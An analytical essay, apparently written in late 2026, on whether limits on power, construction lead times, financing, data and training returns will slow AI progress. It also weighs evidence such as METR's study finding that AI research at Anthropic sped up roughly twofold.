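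Sites like these are limited in number, but a company that runs out of them can build its own power supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a company could build gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to, and that powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves. A shortage of electricity would therefore mostly cause delay. The forecasts still suggest that power could become a constraint around 2030. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW, and warned that power might hold it back even if chips and capital did not, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Government limits on data centres could make power a constraint sooner.

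### Why larger projects take longer

Data centres, power plants and chip factories take time to build, even if every input is available. In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that these construction times would slow the growth of compute.

Their argument begins with investors. Nobody knows how much money a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors will not pay for one all at once. They will pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the company to build the data centre, train a model and sell it, and then decide whether to pay for the next. How long they wait depends on the lead time, which is the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Lead times get longer as projects get bigger:

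| What the developer needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

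Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though later in the same article they put the figure at eight months and say that four is plausible. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected lengthening lead times to delay this to around 2035.

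An increase of less than a hundredfold causes a delay of five years because the delays accumulate, as a simplified calculation shows. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a power of ten, so it adds about four months to the lead time of every later round of investment. If a round originally took a year, the first now takes 16 months, the next 20, and so on. After five rounds the total delay is 0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or about five years. If each tenfold increase added only four months in total, the delay would be under two years.

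Spending has not slowed since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. In June, Bogaart and colleagues noted that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the technology companies that own most of the large data centres, had quadrupled since GPT-4's release and was following an earlier projection.

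One reason is that investors saw results much sooner than Edelman and Ho assumed. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, long before the data centres it had just ordered were finished. Companies also build large sites in phases, so the first building can earn money while they work on the next. Some projects are also moving faster than expected. In 2025, Epoch AI cited Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana as an example of a four-to-five-year lead time, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to become the world's largest AI data centre in January 2028.

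But the plans for the next two years show some slowing. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would have about 5 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, whereas the plan for Hyperion was 3.7 million. Epoch AI also knew of no site that would overtake SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million, before October 2027. Companies may have announced or enlarged other sites since June, and they can spread a training run over several sites.

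Lead times will get longer as spending on AI grows. If OpenAI's spending keeps tripling, it will pass $300 billion a year in 2028. Edelman and Ho expect chipmakers to need new factories at that scale, and planning for a factory that opens in 2028 had to begin in 2023 or 2024. If growth in their total compute slows, developers can give training a larger share of it, which Edelman and Ho thought could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

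### Money

In April 2026, the hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI, which also counted other buyers, estimated that total capital spending on AI was close to an annual rate of $1 trillion, or about 3% of US GDP. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to fund any further increase from reserves, borrowing or new shares.

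Until the autumn, lenders were willing to finance AI chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. A separate company borrowed about $34.5 billion of this to buy Google-designed chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers much of the loss on $30 billion of that debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection, is repaid after the protected debt, and pays 8.5%. The remaining $15 billion or so financed five data centres, with Google backing the rent.

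Epoch AI concluded from this in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value in a day. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

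Politics was only part of the cause. Interest rates had risen in late summer, Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November before the company rehired him, and investors had begun to ask what the spending would earn. By 25 November, an index of chip companies had fallen more than 43% from its June peak, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

The growth of compute depends more on borrowing costs than on share prices. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to almost 18%, a rate at which a company can hardly build a data centre at a profit. The cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave reached a record, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. This undermines the August conclusion, because Anthropic's lenders had relied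 on the credit of Alphabet and Broadcom. Broadcom's shares had fallen 41% from their high. Both companies can still pay, but the loans they guarantee may now carry higher interest rates.

The strongest developers can still raise money. Anthropic took in $91 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). In the third quarter, it was spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If that spending keeps quadrupling, it will total about $87 billion over the following twelve months. Customers will pay part of that, but after the first year Anthropic would need either much more revenue or another fundraising of historic size.

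A credit squeeze would take time to affect AI models. Lenders have already committed the money for Anthropic's chips and expect to pay out about $24 billion of it by summer 2027. Orders had not collapsed in November either. The server maker Dell raised its annual forecast that month for the third time that year. Because lead times are one to three years, a squeeze would most threaten the capacity that companies would otherwise open in 2028 and later.

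Growth in AI compute would slow even if spending only stopped rising. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the stock at the end of the year was new. Suppose the stock triples again and spending then stays flat, while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past. In the first flat year, companies would add 1.3 × 2/3 = 0.87 of the existing stock, so it would grow 1.9-fold instead of threefold. In the second year it would grow 1.6-fold. Leading developers could partly offset the slowdown for a year or two by taking a larger share of the stock, as they do now.

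Most estimates of when money will run short fall near the end of the decade. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Epoch AI reaches a similar view. Once developers had absorbed the rest of the world's chips, they could keep growing fourfold only if capital spending more than doubled every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The world could afford that only if AI sped up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* points out that revenue cannot keep growing three- or fourfold a year either, because the companies would soon be as large as any in the world. The November fall makes an earlier date more plausible, but a few weeks of trading are too little evidence to settle it.

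### From less compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a slowdown in compute growth and finds that AI progress would slow in proportion. If compute grew half as fast, so would the time horizon.

The model has two equations. The first links the time horizon Y to effective compute, with A for algorithmic efficiency and C for training compute:

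Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how efficiency improves when researchers spend an amount of compute E on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute.

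If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate g. The time horizon then grows at the rate

ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% of additional effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by roughly 37%. They treat ε as constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

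As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. In both families, the horizon rose with compute along nearly the same straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, so they do not consider the evidence decisive.

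They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI system would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would happen after compute growth slows. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer, and even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

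The crucial assumption is that compute alone drives algorithmic progress, and that adding researchers, whether human or AI, makes no difference. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. The paper acknowledges this and claims accuracy only up to the point where such a process begins.

Later data fit the model less well. When it was published, time horizons had been doubling every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year, and OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate. Horizons now double roughly every four months, which is eightfold a year. If they grew strictly in proportion to research compute, that compute would also have had to grow about eightfold a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. METR likewise ruled out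 faster compute growth as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. The model's projected dates are also out of date. If horizons keep doubling every four months from the 12 hours measured in February 2026, they will reach a working month of about 167 hours in 2027. The model may still be right that a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress, but compute is evidently not the only thing driving that progress.

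### How far would compute growth have to fall?

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. In powers of ten, that is 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 a year.

Now suppose compute growth falls to twofold a year, roughly what a freeze in spending would produce. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, effective compute grows by 0.78 powers of ten a year (0.30 from compute and 0.48 from algorithms), which is 34% slower than before. But if efficiency gains shrink in proportion to compute growth, as in the model, their contribution falls from 0.48 to 0.21. Effective compute then grows by 0.51 powers of ten a year, which is 57% slower than before.

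If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 9 points a year instead of 14 in the first case, and by about 6 in the second. Only the second case would be a sharp slowdown.

The result depends much less on how fast efficiency is improving, which nobody knows well. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a rate of 3.5-fold a year from the growth of time horizons, with a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Their estimate is close to an earlier one by Ho and colleagues (2024). The table shows what different rates imply if compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold.

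| Efficiency gain per year | Fall in pace if gains are independent of compute | Fall in pace if gains are proportional to compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (low end of the interval) | 40% | 57% |
| 3-fold (the example) | 34% | 57% |
| 3.5-fold (central estimate) | 32% | 57% |
| 37-fold (high end) | 18% | 57% |

If efficiency gains are independent of compute, a sharp slowdown would require efficiency to improve less than 1.25-fold a year, which is below every value in the interval. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But that price also reflects cheaper chips and companies' profit margins, so it does not measure how efficiently developers train new models.

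The true figure probably lies between those in the two columns, because research needs both compute and people. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the model, giving it about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and compute one third. They also assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. With those values, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to twofold cuts the pace by 50%, which is the threshold for a sharp slowdown. If AI agents add to the research workforce faster than hiring does, the pace will fall by less.

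## Could the training methods stop yielding gains?

Even with plenty of chips, electricity and money, AI progress would slow sharply if extra compute stopped making models much better. Critics give four reasons to expect this: each gain takes a large multiple of the compute used before, human-written text is running out, reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to improve a model, and language models may lack abilities that experts need.

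As of early December 2026, the measurements show no stall. While studying Anthropic, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would block progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

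### Small gains from large multiples of compute

During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as resources grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute (or model size, or the amount of data), L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot fall below, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows. An influential 2020 study put α at about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). With those values, and ignoring the floor, doubling a model's size lowers its loss by about 5%, and doubling its data by about 6%.

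Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that such small exponents make the approach unsustainable. They put the typical range at 0.05 to 0.10. The table shows the implications of exponents in that range.

| Increase in resources | Fall in loss if α = 0.05 | Fall in loss if α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3% | 7% |
| 10-fold | 11% | 21% |
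| 100-fold | 21% | 37% |
| 1,000-fold | 29% | 50% |

They also cite a theory of why the exponents are small. It assumes that the data vary in d independent directions and that a model approximates a smooth function by dividing that space into small pieces of width s. The number of pieces N grows as s^(−d), while the squared error of a straight-line fit within each piece shrinks as s^4. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d). With d at around 100, their figure for modern chatbots, the exponent α, which equals 4/d, is only 0.04.

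But the formula doesn't predict a stall while compute keeps growing exponentially. If α is 0.10 and compute grows fivefold a year, the loss falls by 15% every year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold and the loss falls by 24%. The loss would then halve in about two and a half years, and physical compute would grow about 60-fold in that time, compared with the 1,000-fold growth needed without efficiency gains. Small exponents make progress expensive, so this argument depends mostly on whether developers can keep buying more compute.

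Researchers also dispute which exponent matters. Part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The widely used Chinchilla scaling law separates this irreducible loss from the avoidable loss, which has an exponent of about 1/3. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes eight times as many parameters and eight times as much data, which means 64 times the compute, since compute grows with the product of the two. Succi and colleagues reply that irreducible loss dominates in large models, so the total loss still falls slowly. That is true, but the total then understates how much the model is still learning.

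Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that doubling effective compute lengthens the time horizon by roughly 37%, a much larger change than the fall in loss. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds smaller returns on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where ten times the compute adds only one or two percentage points. But its fitted curve levels off near 95%, and scores on any test flatten as they approach the maximum.

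A developer could test the argument that returns are diminishing by giving several generations of pretrained models the same later training and publishing the results. The argument would be wrong if each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added as much capability as the last.

### The supply of human-written text

The argument that a shortage of data could end the gains from training has three premises: larger training runs need more text, people write new text too slowly to keep up, and nothing else can replace human-written text.

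The first two are sound for pretraining. If developers increase model size and data equally, a fivefold yearly increase in compute requires 2.2 times as much text each year, so the amount they need doubles about every ten months. Epoch AI has projected that developers will exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. A 12-member expert panel convened by Stanford University concluded in November 2026 that developers were already running short of new, high-quality data for scaling, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). The panel still expects further progress from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

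The third premise is weaker. Developers can train on the same text more than once, although each additional pass helps less, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes. They can also train on text written by models, known as synthetic data. According to the data policy blog Data Stewards, Stanford's annual AI Index found in 2026 that mixing synthetic and real data speeds up training but doesn't produce better models than high-quality real data alone. Purely synthetic data works only in smaller or narrower settings.

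BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of the same survey, puts the speed-up at five to ten times and concludes that a shortage is not imminent. But the speed-up saves compute without raising the level a model can reach once the real text is used up. Careful data selection may help more. BestHub cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model trained on heavily filtered data, which matches Grok 4 on benchmarks with about a ninetieth of its parameters.

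Reinforcement learning has changed the shortage of training data more than synthetic text has, because it needs tasks that can be scored rather than human writing to imitate. This moves the shortage to fields where attempts are expensive to score.

To refute the data argument, a developer would have to train two models with the same compute, one on fresh human text and the other mostly on repeated or synthetic text, and show that the second is at least as good across a wide range of work. The AI Index suggests that, when it was written, nobody had done this for a large general model.

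### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

If pretraining runs out of text, further gains will depend heavily on how well reinforcement learning can replace it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is a very poor replacement. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising with compute.

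In one graph, letting the model reason with 100 times as much compute raises its score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord finds a similar slope in OpenAI's training curve for o3, the next model.

He then compares both methods with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that matching one such step with longer reasoning takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Matching it with reinforcement learning takes twice as many powers of ten, or about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

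| Method | Extra compute to go from 20% to 80% on AIME | Extra compute to match one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | no estimate | 100-fold |
| Longer reasoning at run time | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5-fold, and later increases each multiply it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that the two already cost the same for Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 would be the last cheap one. After that, developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money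 every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer reasoning useful, but disputes both of Ord's conclusions. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (fragments of text) to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds in eight months. At the tenfold rate, a task that cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

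The 10,000-fold figure is also uncertain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its graphs, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Epoch AI cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a better reinforcement-learning method more than doubled the slope. If it did the same for frontier models, the million-fold increase in Ord's estimate would shrink to about 1,000-fold, which is still ten times worse than pretraining but no longer hopeless.

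Epoch AI's first point answers only part of the objection, because prices fall for capabilities that already exist, and progress at the frontier depends on what new ones cost when they first appear. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. Median spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers reached $2,400 a day in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000.

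Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a better reason to think that cost won't stop progress soon. Frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer. Redwood's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model uses more compute on a larger task even if it is no less efficient, so rising costs are weak evidence that developers are getting progress from ever longer reasoning. Running many agents in parallel may be worse value. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* finds that extra agents speed up work but that their benefit on harder problems often fades quickly.

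Progress has not slowed since Ord's essay. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 19 points a year since GPT-5. This counts against an early stall, but it doesn't refute his explanation, because the index doesn't separate gains due to better training from gains due to longer reasoning. A direct test would hold the length of a model's reasoning fixed and increase reinforcement learning until it cost far more than pretraining. Ord would be wrong if scores kept rising at an affordable cost.

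### Abilities that language models may lack

Other critics think developers are building the wrong kind of system, one that no affordable amount of training would make an expert. Their argument needs two premises: that experts rely on some particular ability, and that current methods cannot produce it or a good enough substitute. These critics usually defend the first premise more thoroughly than the second.

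**Learning on the job.** Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models don't remember what people teach them. A new employee gets better over months of corrections, but using a model doesn't change the parameters set in training, so it starts each task with the same ones. Developers can work around this by giving agents written notes or training new models on records of earlier work. These methods may be enough for some jobs, but the evidence so far comes from tasks that last hours or days. If an agent joined a company and improved over several months as much as a good new hire, without retraining by its developer, that would refute the claim.

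Reinforcement learning has little feedback with which to teach research judgement, because a researcher may wait a year to learn whether an idea was good. Kirgis and colleagues saw the resulting weakness in agents that abandoned promising ideas after a few hours. Defenders of current methods can reply that judgement may improve with general capability, or that developers can train models on experts' verdicts. The claim that weak feedback limits agents' judgement would be refuted if experts funded agents' research proposals as often as those of successful scientists, without knowing who wrote them, and the projects worked out as well.

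Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system cannot learn how the world behaves from text alone. He wants AI to learn to predict the consequences of actions, largely from video and other sensory data. Succi and colleagues also call for more attention to physical insight and "world models" rather than ever more parameters. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon automate surgery or plumbing. It matters less for AI research, which people do on computers, so an AI could become a superhuman AI researcher without this physical understanding. A system built on a language model that handled unfamiliar physical tasks as well as a person would refute LeCun's claim.

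**Reliability.** The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he concedes there is an argument that things are improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. His prediction is now partly about money, but the technical part would be proven wrong if models ran for months in ordinary businesses and made fewer serious errors than the staff they replaced.

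### The record of earlier predictions

Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The idea spread more widely in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

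The reports were partly right about pretraining. Ord, writing a year later, also says that it had stalled. But developers had already begun to scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, said that companies mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and that reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024. AI progress as a whole did not stop after the reports. On Epoch AI's index, its pace more than doubled.

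AI models have improved quickly on two sets of very hard math problems. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems, and Terence Tao expected the hardest to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Five months later, o4-mini scored roughly 27%. In July 2025, Epoch AI added a harder tier, on which the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best models.

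Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law, was meant to be the last academic test of its kind. When the exam was released in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 reached 44.7% about a year later, according to Understanding AI.

This record is a reason to distrust confident claims that progress is about to stop, but it is weaker evidence that developers will always overcome the next obstacle. They overcame the slowdown in pretraining by using a method on which they had spent almost nothing, and they can make those first cheap gains only once. To overcome another slowdown, they would need another neglected method or much better algorithms.

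### Do the gains carry over to work that is hard to grade?

Both benchmarks have answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, so high scores might reflect a general rise in ability or only skill at problems of that kind.

A program can pass its tests and still be poor work. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in open-source programs and scores each fix with automated tests. In March 2026, METR reported that the people who maintain those programs would reject about half of the fixes that passed.

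The gap is larger inside AI companies. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections from benchmark scores give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He argues that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's own data partly support him. The table shows the success rates that TechRadar reports, along with a rough calculation that fits METR's curve to each pair of rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours in the two groups.

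| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated task length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of tasks that agents completed with 50% success doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark, but the length at 80% success barely changed. So gains did carry over to real research work, but mainly as a better chance of success on long tasks rather than dependable performance on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

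Models have not yet shown comparable gains on some of the work that is hardest to grade. For the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Repeating both exercises with later models would help show whether judgement improves along with the skills software can check. If the designs stay useless while benchmark scores keep rising, critics of the current methods will have much stronger evidence than they had in 2024.

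## Will AI that does AI research outrun the limits?

Shortages and diminishing returns slow AI only if researchers fail to find ways around them, and AI models now help with that search. Better models do more of the research that produces the next models, so the cycle could in principle speed itself up. As of early December 2026, AI is making research at Anthropic considerably faster, but nobody has shown that the process could sustain itself. Whether it can depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how many chips it takes to test them.

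### A model of the feedback loop

In a simple growth model, each doubling of the total research done so far produces r doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that models become cheaper to run as efficiency rises. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes more work, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

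2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows the result in months if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6 | 4.8 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 39 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 372 |

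Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the AI researchers multiply faster than the ideas get harder, and fades when r is below 1, even though no human is holding it back. At r = 2, the doublings shorten so fast that the formula gives infinitely many of them within 41 months. That can't happen, so the model must fail before then.

Whitfill and colleagues use an equation for algorithmic progress in which r is λ/β, and we can roughly estimate r from their figures. They put past efficiency gains at 3.5-fold a year, while OpenAI's research compute grew a little over threefold a year. The base-10 logarithms of these growth rates are 0.54 and 0.52, and their ratio gives an r of about 1. But the 95% interval for the efficiency gain runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so r could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3. We therefore can't tell from past data whether progress in a fully automated loop would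 accelerate or fade. This estimate also assumes that all past progress came from compute and none from people.

### Why experiments weaken the loop

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Testing a new training method requires training models with it, usually a small one first and then larger ones, because some methods that help small models fail at scale. A company could run a million copies of an excellent AI researcher, and they could still have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

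Whitfill and colleagues' appendix gives labour about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and compute one third. With those weights, if AI labour doubles and experiment compute stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.6, instead of 2. The loop then sustains itself only if r is above 1.5. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency would take 26% longer than the last.

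Even if the loop fades on a fixed stock of chips, it makes each additional chip more valuable. Suppose r is 1 and a company doubles its chips, so it can run twice as many agents and experiments. The extra research eventually doubles efficiency. The more efficient agents then do more research, which adds two thirds of a doubling, then four ninths, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 doublings, compared with one without the loop.

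Once AI does all the research, the research workforce runs on chips, so slower growth in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress in the same proportion. Extra AI agents may reduce the effect of a chip shortage for a year or two, but over a longer period they make progress more dependent on chips.

These weights rest on the assumption that clever researchers can partly make up for missing experiments. If they can't, the limit is stricter. For example, when half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments and AI speeds up only the other half, even infinitely fast researchers can at most double the pace. But AI may reduce the number of experiments a project needs by choosing better ideas or catching a bug before it wastes a week of computing. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. Only the companies have the data to measure how much a shortage of experiments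 would slow their research.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR got closer to that data than any outsider had before. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, internal surveys and records of spending on agents, according to METR's description, quoted by Zvi. METR also interviewed about 15 employees and met often with the two Anthropic researchers it thought knew most about measuring the acceleration. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

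The main calculation compares how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. It gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other analyses of the data give quite different figures.

| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
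| METR, range across methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

The 1.4 figure is close to the whole frontier's speed-up since GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public index. Either Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, or a year of data from one company exaggerates the change.

METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, not to research judgment. However, the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI thinks drove the acceleration it found earlier, can't explain much of the later one, because METR's baseline (March 2024 to October 2025) already includes most of that change.

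The speed-up is more certain than the estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research, and that its fully autonomous contributions are still minor but may soon matter more.

METR had little reason to exaggerate. It takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access and free model usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). Zvi writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

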